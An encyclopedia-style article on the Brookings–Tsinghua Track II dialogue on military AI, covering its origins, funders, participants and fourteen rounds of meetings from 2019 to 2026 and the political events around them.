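# The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on artificial intelligence and international security

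## How the dialogue began and what it is for

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on artificial intelligence and international security is a series of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts about the military and security uses of AI. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run it together since October 2019. Each institution brings its own team, whose members cannot commit their governments to anything. More than 40 members of the two teams met in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026 for what CISS (2026) counts as the fourteenth round.

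Diplomats call an exchange of this kind a Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials of different countries talk without representing their governments. Track 1 talks are official meetings between governments. American and Chinese officials held their first on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Track 1.5 talks mix serving officials with outsiders. One such China–US series began in 2023 and held its third meeting in Beijing in August 2026. People from Chinese government departments, think-tank scholars and an American delegation attended, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026).

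In Brookings' podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a member of the US team, gave two reasons why a government would want outsiders to hold these talks. He was speaking with Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings. Edelman argued that participants in a Track II meeting can try out ideas on which the two countries' policies might overlap, while the governments keep "total deniability" because neither has proposed the ideas itself. He also said that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of a single question.

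### The founding in 2019

Brookings and Tsinghua had dealt with each other long before their dialogue on AI. Brookings, founded in 1916, announced a joint Brookings–Tsinghua Center in Beijing in 2006, according to Wikipedia's *Brookings Institution*. CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, and her colleague Zhu Rongsheng wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (2024) that the center began studying AI's effect on national security in 2018. CISS also organises the World Peace Forum, which Tsinghua has hosted since 2012 for former politicians, think-tank heads and strategists, according to CISS's *World Peace Forum Special Video Conference Holds Sub-Forum*.

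The dialogue came out of that forum. AI was on the programme by July 2018, when Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, helped chair the discussions, as the American researcher Lora Saalman reported in EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum* (2018). On 9 July 2019, CISS gave AI its own session, with 16 experts on two panels (CISS, 2019). Fu, by then the chair of CISS, moderated. The speakers on military AI disagreed about how much it mattered. Saalman thought it could improve early warning and also feed arms races. Tom Stefanick, a visiting researcher at Brookings, expected AI to leave most military systems much as they were for the foreseeable future.

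At a public webinar on 10 January 2025, Xiao said that Brookings approached Fu after the July session and asked whether the two institutions could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security (Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025, automated transcript). She did not name the person who made the approach. Both sides, she said, felt that AI could one day threaten peace on a large scale and that the two leading countries ought to talk about it. The first round took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019, about fifteen weeks after the July session, according to CISS's report on the third round (2020).

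Other people involved describe the beginning a little differently. Xiao and Zhu credit the project jointly to Fu and to John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings. Chris Meserole, who worked on AI at Brookings and helped set up the dialogue, placed its start in "2018 or so". Andrew Forrest, the Australian philanthropist whose foundation helps pay for it, traced it to a conversation he had late in the last decade with a "very senior leader". These versions can all be true if people were discussing the idea in 2018 and Brookings made its formal request in July 2019. They differ mainly in who gets the credit, and all come from people with a stake in the dialogue, speaking or writing about five years later.

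The two teams kept their discussions confidential until December 2020. After three rounds, their leaders published a pair of essays that month in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020).

### Why Brookings wanted it

At the webinar, Meserole gave two reasons for starting the dialogue. One was the fear of an arms race. He described how a new technology turns out to have military uses, one state invests heavily in it, and a rival sees this and decides it must do the same. Each build-up then leads to the next, and the two states can end up in a war that neither wanted.

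Around 2018, people in Washington and Beijing often talked of an AI arms race. Deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, had produced startling results, most famously AlphaGo, a program that beat the top human players of the board game Go. The two governments had very little trust in each other and communicated little, least of all about AI. Meserole worried that each side would build up its AI capabilities while guessing at the other's purposes. A dialogue would at least let each side explain its intentions, how it understood the technology and how it expected the technology to develop.

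Allen had made much the same case in 2020, using the international relations term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety look like threats to another. He also argued that limits on military AI are easiest to agree on early, because armed forces will be reluctant to give up any of it once they have paid for it and written it into their plans and doctrine. He thought governments had missed that chance with cybersecurity, where serious debate began only after the networks existed and attackers were already exploiting them.

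Meserole saw one danger peculiar to AI. If each side believes the other does not understand how AI systems fail and is fielding them without proper safeguards, each has a motive to cut corners to avoid falling behind. That motive weakens if experts on both sides can show that they know how these systems fail. Meserole thought that memos the teams exchanged in the early rounds had helped in this way.

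The arms-race argument is convincing only to the extent that the danger comes from states misreading each other. If two states read each other correctly and each wants the upper hand, a better channel of communication will not slow them down much. The webinar's panelists were unsure that "arms race" was the right term. Meserole said that it depended on the definition. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar on the Chinese team, said that every government takes a military interest in AI and that it was still unclear whether this amounted to a race. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, from the US team, said that technology drives an arms race when it makes states' intentions uncertain or offensive campaigns more likely, and that a dialogue can address both.

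Another difficulty, which Schneider raised, is that nobody in the dialogue can speak directly for either country's military. The two teams can only offer each other informed opinions about what those militaries intend.

### The nuclear comparison

Meserole's other reason explains why the talks were bilateral. In nuclear non-proliferation, he said, constructive norms appeared first between two powers and then spread to others. He and his colleagues hoped that AI might follow the same path, with the two countries investing most in it agreeing on norms that other states would then adopt.

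He also granted that AI is very unlike nuclear technology in many ways. Edelman has since named what is probably the most important difference: AI is "a private sector invention", made with a lot of help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it. Companies build the leading systems, so Washington and Beijing do not own AI the way governments own the nuclear weapons they agree to limit. Both countries also worry about non-state groups using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which a bargain between two governments would not by itself prevent. Edelman noted that intergovernmental talks generally exclude companies.

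Checking compliance is another weak point. Lu, who works on cybersecurity, said that states spent years on norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace but could not verify who was following them, so they began accusing one another. AI in a weapon is also software, so any rule about it will probably have the same problem.

The comparison works better for one narrow question, whether a machine should ever decide to launch a nuclear weapon, because the governments control what they are making rules about. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over that decision in Lima in November 2024, and two months later Meserole said there was some evidence for his theory. Evidence that the principle has spread to other countries is harder to find. In the CISS collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026),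 Sun Chenghao proposed, as a future step, that the two countries encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle.

### What the two sides set out to do

The Chinese side's main expectation, as Xiao described it, was close to Meserole's. It wanted a channel of communication, and enough mutual understanding and trust to keep the two countries from misreading each other. She named three pieces of work that the teams took on for that purpose:

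- They tried to identify the safety and security risks of AI.
- They looked for a degree of consensus on rules for military AI, covering such matters as how a system identifies targets, whether its use complies with international law, what data it learns from and how safe it is.
- They began a glossary, so that each team could tell precisely what the other meant by a term.

The glossary seems to have come out of the talks themselves. Colin Kahl, who leads the US team, said participants noticed early on that their lack of shared definitions was holding them back.

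Fu's 2020 essay shows why the Chinese side sought rules for AI weapons rather than a ban. She thought that a worldwide ban would be hard to reach, that negotiations over one would drag on, and that the militarisation of AI was "all but inevitable", so it made more sense to hold such weapons to existing international law. According to Allen, the first three rounds covered whether some targets or places should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, and how human oversight and the legal principle that force must be proportionate can keep a clash from escalating. They also covered whether some data should be off limits for training, whether states should promise not to corrupt each other's training data, and what part the two countries should play in making international norms.

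Allen wrote that both sides agreed from the outset that the dialogue's "primary value" would lie in learning how each side reaches decisions about AI-enabled weapons. Common norms were a secondary goal, to be pursued only "if possible". The organisers also had the longer-term aim of getting the two governments to talk. Fu called for official discussions in 2020, when there were no sustained ones. Hass and Kahl wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* in April 2024 that the teams had kept quiet partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

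In 2025, Xiao thought that the dialogue had met its original objectives, although tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and limited. She counted trust among the results. A year and a half later, Edelman said that the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The two statements need not conflict, since Xiao was talking about the experts who meet and Edelman about their governments.

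### Who pays

According to Hass and Kahl, the Minderoo Foundation, which is Forrest's charity, and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, have funded the dialogue. Berggruen's interest is clear from an essay by its co-founder Nathan Gardels, who edits *Noema*, the magazine that published Fu's and Allen's essays. *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* argued that the two countries were bound to clash but also had to cooperate, and that both would gain from a code of conduct to prevent machines acting outside human control from leading them into catastrophe.

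Minderoo Foundation's *Genie in a bottle* describes Forrest as having been "quietly facilitating" the conversations since 2019. He has a more specific aim, which he sums up as "no harm to citizens". At the webinar he said that he wants people to keep the decision over nuclear weapons, and that he hopes AI will direct force at military targets and the people who decide on war, and spare everyone else. In his view, leaders who knew they would be in direct danger would hesitate to start a war, much as nuclear weapons have held off another world war for 80 years.

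Neither Meserole nor Xiao listed anything like this among the dialogue's aims. It also fits badly with the worry about unwanted wars, because leaders who expect a sudden strike on themselves may have reason to strike first. Forrest, who funds the project, also makes large claims for its results. In *Andrew Forrest speaks out on concerns for unconstrained AI use*, Caporn quoted him as saying that the forum's work "underpinned" the agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons.

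The only published figures are for donations to Brookings as a whole, so how much went to the dialogue is not public. Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) lists Minderoo among the donors of $1,000,000 to $1,999,999 for July 2024 to June 2025 and does not list Berggruen. Brookings (2022), which covers the 2022 fiscal year, and Brookings (2023), which covers July to December 2022, both list Berggruen among the donors of $250,000 to $499,999 and do not mention Minderoo. A donor missing from a list may still have given money, because Brookings lets some non-profit donors remain anonymous and a half-year list can miss a payment.

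Brookings attached its standard statement on independence to Hass and Kahl's article. According to the statement, the institution has a diverse array of funders and each publication gives only its authors' views. Kahl repeated the commitment to independence at the webinar as he handed over to Forrest. The statement does not cover who chooses the subjects. Xiao and Zhu wrote that the organisers settled topics, venues, formats and participants by consultation. "Organisers" here sounds like the two hosts, but Fu and Allen had named both funders among the organisers. The early agenda overlaps with Forrest's concern, since limits on targets and proportionate force both protect civilians. But these are standard parts of the law of war, and two teams of security experts would very likely have chosen them without prompting.

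### Other US–China talks on AI

The dialogue is one of several between the United States and China that cover AI. China-US Focus calls it one of the earlier Track II projects on AI, which is a safer claim than Caporn's that it was the first time the two nations had held talks on the subject. Some of the others discuss AI as part of a different topic. In October 2025, a Track II dialogue on the digital economy recommended that the two countries keep discussing AI safety, according to the National Committee on United States–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025). The Grandview Institute and the British mediation group Inter Mediate organise a separate series on strategic stability, which has covered AI's effect on nuclear security, according to CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that supports the series.

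The May 2024 meeting in Thailand between American and Chinese experts on military AI was not a round of this dialogue, though it is especially easy to mistake for one. It took place at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* includes interviews with two of the Americans, who describe a meeting much like the Brookings–Tsinghua ones, with imaginary crises and long arguments over definitions. But the article mentions neither Brookings nor Tsinghua, and the series it describes had taken up AI by about 2018, before the first Brookings–Tsinghua round. The Thailand meeting also doesn't fit the numbering of the rounds, since the ninth was held in Munich in February 2024 and the tenth in Bali that June.

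## Who takes part and how close they are to their governments

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen led the dialogue in its early years. Allen had commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan before he became president of Brookings in November 2017, according to the Brookings Institution's *John R. Allen*. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, has since taken over the American side, while Tsinghua academics now speak for the Chinese side. The other participants include lawyers, engineers, political scientists, retired colonels, staff of military universities and an executive from an AI company.

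### Changes of leadership

The first six rounds took place while Allen was president of Brookings. He and Fu spoke at the sixth, on 7 April 2022, and CISS (2022) described them as the project's two chairpersons. Allen resigned from Brookings on 12 June (Brookings Institution, *Brookings leadership update*, 2022). Federal investigators were then looking into whether he had illegally lobbied for Qatar (Suderman and Mustian, *Brookings president resigns amid FBI probe on secret lobbying for Qatar*, 2022). In January 2023 his lawyer said that the Justice Department had closed the case without charging him. Nobody has suggested that the matter was connected to the dialogue.

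Kahl could not have taken over at once, because he was still under secretary of defense for policy, the Pentagon's top policy official. The Hill's *Pentagon’s top policy official to step down in July* reported that he would leave in July 2023 and return to his professorship at Stanford. Less than three months after leaving, on 29 September, he spoke to Chinese experts at the eighth round of the unofficial dialogue, in Milan, where CISS (2023) described him as a former under secretary. His Pentagon office had been responsible for the January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The footnotes to Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) show that the US team took its definition of such a weapon from that directive, and Kahl was well placed to explain it to the Chinese team.

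Ryan Hass took part in both periods. He was the US project lead by the fifth round, in October 2021 (CISS 2021), and was still moderating sessions three years later.

On the Chinese side, Tsinghua professor Li Bin was team lead at the third round in October 2020, according to CISS. A year later the project lead was Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Fu remained chair while the day-to-day leadership moved from a civilian university to a military one.

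Fu does not appear in CISS's accounts of the eighth, tenth, eleventh or thirteenth rounds. Three people from CISS spoke instead. Chen Qi, a deputy director, closed the tenth round with Kahl in June 2024, and Xiao Qian, the other deputy director, closed the eleventh with him that October. Xiao is also vice dean of Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI (biographical note to Xiao 2026, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*). Da Wei, the director of CISS, spoke alongside Kahl at the thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes Kahl as a former deputy secretary of defense, a more senior post than he actually held.

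These changes have made the two sides less alike than they were in 2019. The Americans have replaced one former senior official with another who left office more recently, while the Chinese have replaced a former vice minister with working academics, at least in public.

### The named participants

Most of the names come from CISS. Its report on the tenth round, held in Bali in June 2024, is the most detailed, listing a dozen participants and their posts (CISS (2024)). The report on the eleventh round, in Venice, adds Melanie Sisson of Brookings (CISS (2024)). The table below gives each person's post at the time and the rounds at which CISS recorded them speaking or moderating. They may well have attended other rounds.

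| Participant | Post at the time | Documented rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Former officials** | | |
| John Allen | President of Brookings; retired Marine general | 3 (2020), 5 (2021), 6 (2022) |
| Fu Ying | Chair of CISS; former vice foreign minister | 3 (2020), 5 (2021), 6 (2022) |
| Colin Kahl | Former under secretary of defense for policy | 8 (2023), 10 and 11 (2024), 13 (2025) |
| **Military institutions** | | |
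| Zhu Qichao | Deputy director, Institute for Defense Technology and Strategic Studies, NUDT | 5 (2021), 8 (2023) |
| Jackie Kerr | Senior research fellow, Institute for National Strategic Studies, US National Defense University | 10 (2024) |
| **State think tanks** | | |
| Liu Chong | Director of international security studies, China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations | 10 (2024) |
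| Lu Chuanying | Deputy director of public policy and innovation studies, Shanghai Institutes for International Studies | 10 (2024) |
| **Universities** | | |
| Xiao Qian | Deputy director, CISS | 8 (2023), 10 and 11 (2024) |
| Chen Qi | Deputy director, CISS | 10 (2024) |
| Da Wei | Director, CISS | 13 (2025) |
| Li Bin | Professor, Tsinghua University | 3 (2020) |
| Sun Chenghao | Fellow, CISS | 10 (2024) |
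| Dong Ting | Fellow, CISS | 10 (2024) |
| Li Qiang | Director, Military Law Institute, China University of Political Science and Law | 10 (2024) |
| David Edelman | Director of a project on technology, the economy and national security, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 10 (2024) |
| Jacquelyn Schneider | Fellow, Hoover Institution, Stanford University | 10 (2024) |
| **Private think tank** | | |
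| Ryan Hass | Senior fellow, Brookings | 5 (2021), 10 and 11 (2024) |
| Chris Meserole | Director of the AI initiative, Brookings | 8 (2023) |
| Melanie Sisson | Fellow, Brookings | 11 (2024) |
| **Company** | | |
| Michael Sellitto | Head of geopolitics and security, Anthropic | 8 (2023), 10 (2024) |

The categories are a little artificial. Hass and Edelman both worked in the Obama White House, so they could also be classed as former officials. Lu has left his state think tank for Tongji University in Shanghai, and Xiao and colleagues list him as a vice dean there.

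CISS has also published two fuller lists of its own people. *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, which CISS published in April 2024, names 17 members of the Chinese team. They include a specialist in human-computer interaction, a scholar of military law and two retired senior colonels, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, who had worked at China's National Defense University. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

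Zhu is not among the 17, although he had helped close the Milan round six months earlier. In August 2024, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) listed him, by then director of his institute, third among the 14 members of the group that wrote the Chinese glossary. Xie Haibin, another NUDT professor, was fourth. Half of the group worked at CISS. Four of the other seven, including the two retired colonels, worked or had worked at a PLA university.

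Brookings has published nothing comparable. Its glossary thanks "the U.S. experts involved" without naming any of them, so readers have to rely mostly on the Chinese host to learn who is on the American team. Other unofficial dialogues are more open. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), a joint statement from the US–China talks on the digital economy, includes a list of both delegations. The greater sensitivity of military AI may explain the difference, and some Chinese members evidently prefer anonymity. It is less clear why the American list is less complete than the Chinese one.

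### How large the teams are

CISS counted more than 20 members of the two teams at the online meeting of October 2021 and more than 30 the following April. It again counted more than 30 at the eighth, tenth, eleventh and thirteenth rounds, though the Milan count included guests, and more than 40 at the fourteenth, in February 2026. CISS does not break these totals down by country, so it is unclear whether the two sides sent equal numbers or which side grew.

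At the January 2025 webinar, Xiao said the Chinese team draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts, not all of whom can attend every round (Brookings). The automated transcript is garbled here and also gives the number as "more than 20". Either number would fit with 17 named members and a few anonymous ones. Xiao said the experts also meet among themselves from time to time to discuss new military uses of AI.

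CISS can also draw on a wider group of experts in China. Nearly 30 experts attended a forum on AI and security that it held in January 2026, including some from China's National Defense University and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, according to CISS (2026). Both institutions have supplied members of the dialogue team, but the forum was a separate event, and its attendance does not indicate the team's size.

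### The military universities and state think tanks

Three of the universities involved have similar names. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), where Zhu works, is a science and engineering university in Changsha. China's National Defense University, where the two retired colonels worked, trains senior officers. Both answer to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA and is chaired by Xi Jinping. The US National Defense University, where Kerr works, belongs to the Department of Defense and answers to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

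Both Chinese institutions work directly with AI. Researchers at a college of China's National Defense University have built an AI "commander" and given it supreme command in computer war games involving every branch of the PLA, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*. They keep it confined to a laboratory.

The US Commerce Department put NUDT, which builds supercomputers, on its Entity List in February 2015. The list is a register of foreign organisations subject to special export controls. NUDT was listed because it had used American components in supercomputers that officials believed were supporting simulations of nuclear explosions, a reason restated in the Federal Register in June 2019. The department extended the entry in 2019 to cover another name and four more locations, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's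 *BIS Adds Entities to the Entity List*. An online compilation of official lists, *National University of Defense Technology (NUDT)*, still included the entry on 29 April 2026.

Anyone sending NUDT an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, which the government refuses by default, according to the terms reproduced in University of Georgia's *Export Control*. The rules do not prohibit meeting Zhu, since they apply to goods, software and technology and exempt published information. But telling someone unpublished technical details can count as an export. An American can therefore discuss with Zhu when a commander should be able to override a weapon, but could commit an offence by explaining how an unreleased system allows this.

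The two state think tanks answer to different parts of the Chinese state. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, Lu's former employer, is under the city's government. Scholars of Chinese intelligence have long identified the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, where Liu Chong works, as part of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency. CISS gives Liu's title but does not mention this connection. In Bali, a month after the two governments held their first official meeting on AI, Liu, Sun Chenghao and Sellitto gave talks on what the governments should discuss in those meetings.

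Tsinghua is a civilian university with military ties. A text published by CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, mentions about $15 million for AI research at the university from a science and technology commission under the Central Military Commission. The funding concerns Tsinghua's computer scientists, not CISS, but it means that choosing only people from civilian universities would not have kept the PLA's interests out of the dialogue.

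### Companies

Sellitto, who works for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, is the only company employee whom CISS has named at a round. In Milan he moderated the session on military scenarios, and in Bali he spoke about the prospects of AI companies and the official talks. Meserole left Brookings after the Milan round to run the Frontier Model Forum, which leading American AI companies set up to work on safety. At the webinar he said that he had taken part in 11 of the dialogue's conversations, which would be every round up to then.

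CISS has not named any participant from a Chinese company. Sellitto spoke about AI companies in Bali, and Lu, the Chinese speaker on the same subject, was an academic at a state think tank. One of the anonymous members could work for a company, but the available evidence suggests that no one on the Chinese team works in the country's AI industry. This gap is important because the companies know the most about how their systems fail.

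Including companies also carries risks. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warned that unofficial talks about advanced AI could reveal what a country's systems can do or spread knowledge of how to build dangerous ones. Someone from an AI developer or an engineer from NUDT has more to give away than a political scientist, so both teams have reasons to be careful about what their best-informed members say.

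### Whether the Chinese participants can speak for themselves

Several of the Chinese participants work, or have worked, for the PLA or the central government, and people in these jobs may be unable to tell Americans anything that Beijing would not want them to. CISS itself carries out research commissioned by the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, according to the introduction to its AI project in Xiao and colleagues. Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security* opens with a decision of the Communist Party's Central Committee and a quotation from Xi. This shows whose priorities he is expected to start from, but it doesn't prove that someone dictated the rest, because Chinese academics often begin this way.

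*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a CISS paper by Li Qiang, ends with a line naming Xiao as the editor and Da Wei as the person who approved it for release. The line mentions no ministry, but it would probably look the same if an official had read the paper first, so it is limited evidence of how close the Chinese team is to its government.

Participants' public statements are better evidence, but they are mixed. At the webinar, Lu doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across the full range of mental tasks), but said this was only his personal understanding. Xiao then said that experts in China argue fiercely about this question. But Beijing has no obvious reason to impose a single view of a technical forecast, so this disagreement does not show how freely they could speak about nuclear weapons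 or Taiwan.

Qi Haotian of Peking University, who is on the April 2024 team list, noted in the 2026 CISS collection that China has repeatedly said it does not seek an AI arms race. He added that in reality neither China nor the United States is willing to look weak, and that both want to use the technology to change things in their own favour. This is franker than the official position, and it appeared under CISS's own name. In the same collection, Xiao praised China's openness to dialogue and asked Washington to change its mindset, without asking the same of Beijing. Chinese participants evidently have some room to depart from the government's line, at least when they spread the blame evenly. How much room they have in closed meetings is unknown.

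A good reply to the objection is that a Chinese team with no ties to the state would be freer but would know much less. This is especially true of the PLA, which had published no official guidance on how it would use AI in war when CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* appeared. Schneider complained at the webinar that American policies on military AI were already public but Chinese ones were not yet. Outside analysts therefore read what Chinese strategists and defence academics write. RAND (2026), for example, drew on more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals. Zhu is the kind of author these analysts study, and in the dialogue Americans can ask him what he meant in his writing.

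This answers the worry that the meetings are pointless, but it doesn't show that the Chinese participants are independent. How much their independence matters depends on what the Americans want from them. A faithful account of the official view is useful for learning how the PLA thinks, perhaps more so than Zhu's private opinion. To persuade someone, though, the Americans need a listener who can change his mind and then argue the point at home. Some of the Chinese participants may be able to do that. The newsletter AI Safety in China included Xiao among experts whose views are not government policy but help shape the debate in China.

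During both of Donald Trump's terms, the American team has had a leader with ties to the Democrats. Allen spoke for Hillary Clinton at the 2016 Democratic convention, and Kahl served under Joe Biden. Kahl can explain how the Pentagon worked in 2023 but is less well placed to explain its current priorities. Kerr is the only named member of the US team who has a documented post in the Defense Department. The Chinese members' connections are probably more up to date, since China has had no change of ruling party.

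Neither host has disclosed whether participants need permission to attend, whether they arrive with instructions, or whom they brief afterward. An American listening to Zhu therefore cannot be sure whether he is giving his own opinion, his university's, or a message that someone asked him to deliver. CISS named no participants in its report on the February 2026 round, the largest so far, so outsiders do not know whether he attended.

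## The rounds since 2019 and why they continued

The two teams met fourteen times between October 2019 and February 2026, about every six months. They held two rounds in person before the pandemic and at least four online during it. Every round since September 2023 has been in person and in a third country.

### The fourteen rounds

Almost all the dates come from CISS, the Chinese host. Its report on the sixth round lists the five before it, including the second, in Munich on 14 February 2020, and the fourth, online on 20 April 2021. Brookings has confirmed the count twice. Hass and Kahl, in an April 2024 article for Brookings, called that February's meeting in Munich the ninth round, and Kahl said at the January 2025 webinar that there had been 11.

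CISS first reported that the teams met for the third round on 26 and 27 October 2020, but it gave the date as 31 October in its reports on the fifth and sixth rounds. The earlier dates must be right, because CISS published its first report on 30 October.

The date of the seventh round is less certain. It took place after the sixth round, on 7 April 2022, and before 10 August 2023, when a joint working group on terminology that the teams had founded at the seventh round met for the first time (CISS, 2023). CISS's interim report of April 2024 gives the number of terms each side had proposed for a glossary "as of February 2023", but the year is probably a misprint for 2024, because the group was still discussing in August 2023 what the glossary should contain. If the printed date were correct, the seventh round would have taken place no later than February 2023.

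| Round | Date | Place or format | Months since the last round | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing | – | Rules for AI-enabled weapons, the focus of the early rounds as a whole |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich | 4 | As for round 1 |
| 3 | 26–27 October 2020 | Online | 8 | Off-limits areas for AI-enabled weapons, proportionality, human supervision, training data |
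| 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online | 6 | Not given in CISS's later lists |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online | 6 | Definitions of military AI terms; five imaginary crises |
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online | 5 | Lethal autonomous weapons; rules for their use; testing before deployment |
| 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Founding of the terminology group; other subjects unknown |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan | 18 since round 6 | Terms; drone swarms; large language models; international governance |
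| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | 5 | First six glossary terms, mostly about weapons and autonomy |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | 4 | 23 terms; AI companies; the official talks; a crisis simulation |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | 4 | Catastrophic risks of advanced AI; disinformation |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | 4 | Terms for AI risks |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | 9 | Ranking of risks; loss of control; non-state actors; AI and nuclear weapons |
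| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | 3 | Loss of control; misuse by non-state actors; nuclear and biological security; AI alignment |

There had been no fifteenth round by June 2026, when Xiao and four colleagues still counted 14.

### The gaps between rounds and the state of relations

The first five rounds were about six months apart on average. The average gap rose to nearly eight months between the fifth and eighth rounds, then fell to four between the eighth and twelfth. The thirteenth round came nine months after the twelfth, and the fourteenth came three months after that.

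The pace of meetings has depended little on who was president of the United States. The teams met three times in the last fifteen months of Donald Trump's first term, eight times in Joe Biden's four years and three times in the first thirteen months of Trump's second term. Individual crises might have affected the pace, since several of the longer gaps coincide with one.

The eight-month gap between the second and third rounds is the easiest to explain. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic less than four weeks after the teams met in Munich, and their next meeting was online. Politics could also have played a part, since in July 2020 the United States closed the Chinese consulate in Houston and China closed the American one in Chengdu.

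After moving online, the teams met more regularly than at any other time, in October, April, October and April. Official contact was poor in this period. ICAS, a Washington institute that studies US–China relations, described senior officials of the two countries as "lacking basic communication" for much of Biden's first two and a half years. At least three rounds took place during those two and a half years.

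The picture is much less clear after April 2022. Relations suffered three shocks in quick succession:

- In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded with large military exercises around the island and called off several channels of communication between the two armed forces.
- In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips, including those that companies use to train AI systems, and of the equipment for making them.
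- In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put off a visit to Beijing.

Only the seventh round took place in the almost eighteen months between the sixth and the eighth, and its date is missing. That date matters more than any other for judging how far politics disrupted the dialogue. If the seventh round was in June 2022, the teams then went fifteen months without a round, starting just before the Taiwan crisis. If it was that winter, they met in the middle of the worst period, and the gaps on either side were only a little longer than usual.

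Xiao and Zhu wrote that the teams kept up two dialogues a year "even during the lowest point" of the relationship. The teams did so in 2020 and 2021, but they held only three rounds across 2022 and 2023, so the claim cannot be true of both those years unless Xiao and Zhu were also counting smaller meetings. The eight rounds in Biden's four years do average two a year.

Even without the balloon, other things could have delayed a round in those eighteen months. China quarantined travellers from abroad until January 2023, which made it difficult for the Chinese side to meet in person. Allen also left Brookings more than a year before Kahl was free to take over.

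The faster pace from late 2023 is just as hard to attribute to one cause. Relations were improving, and ICAS called the second half of 2023 a "veritable gabfest" compared with what came before. But the Milan round took place almost seven weeks before Biden and Xi met in California that November. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had also made AI a far more urgent subject, and the teams needed to discuss their work on the glossary often.

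The nine-month gap in 2025 coincides closely with the tariff dispute. The twelfth round went ahead nine days after the first new American tariff on Chinese goods took effect. By April the new American tariffs had reached 145 per cent and the Chinese ones 125 per cent. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), described repeated games of chicken, with tariffs high enough to stop trade and export controls that could have paralysed global supply chains. In her account, a truce followed because each government saw how much harm the other could still do. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and the thirteenth round opened in Dubai sixteen days later.

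The teams' return to talks in Dubai probably did not depend on the truce. More than 30 people travelled there for a two-day meeting, so the organisers had probably fixed the date well before the two presidents met. The dispute had not kept the teams from seeing each other, either. On 25 September, members of both attended a roundtable on military AI in New York at Minderoo's invitation, according to CISS (2025). Hass moderated, and Xiao and Edelman jointly described the dialogue's progress and next steps.

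CISS also kept talking to other Americans. On 3 April, the day after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, its experts met online with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, to discuss AI competition and the spread of AI to developing countries (CISS, 2025).

Participants' accounts are better evidence that politics mattered than these coincidences, which do not show that any crisis caused a gap. Xiao told the Brookings webinar that the teams found it harder to hold their dialogues when more sanctions were coming out. She did not say which sanctions or whether they had ever forced a postponement. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow on the Chinese team, also recalled a time when substantive dialogue between the two countries became increasingly difficult.

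Sanctions were bound to affect this dialogue more than most because many of them concerned AI. The chip controls were meant to hold back China's AI, and the university that employed the Chinese project lead, Zhu Qichao, was on an American export blacklist. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, called AI the most sensitive and volatile element of US–China technology relations in 2025.

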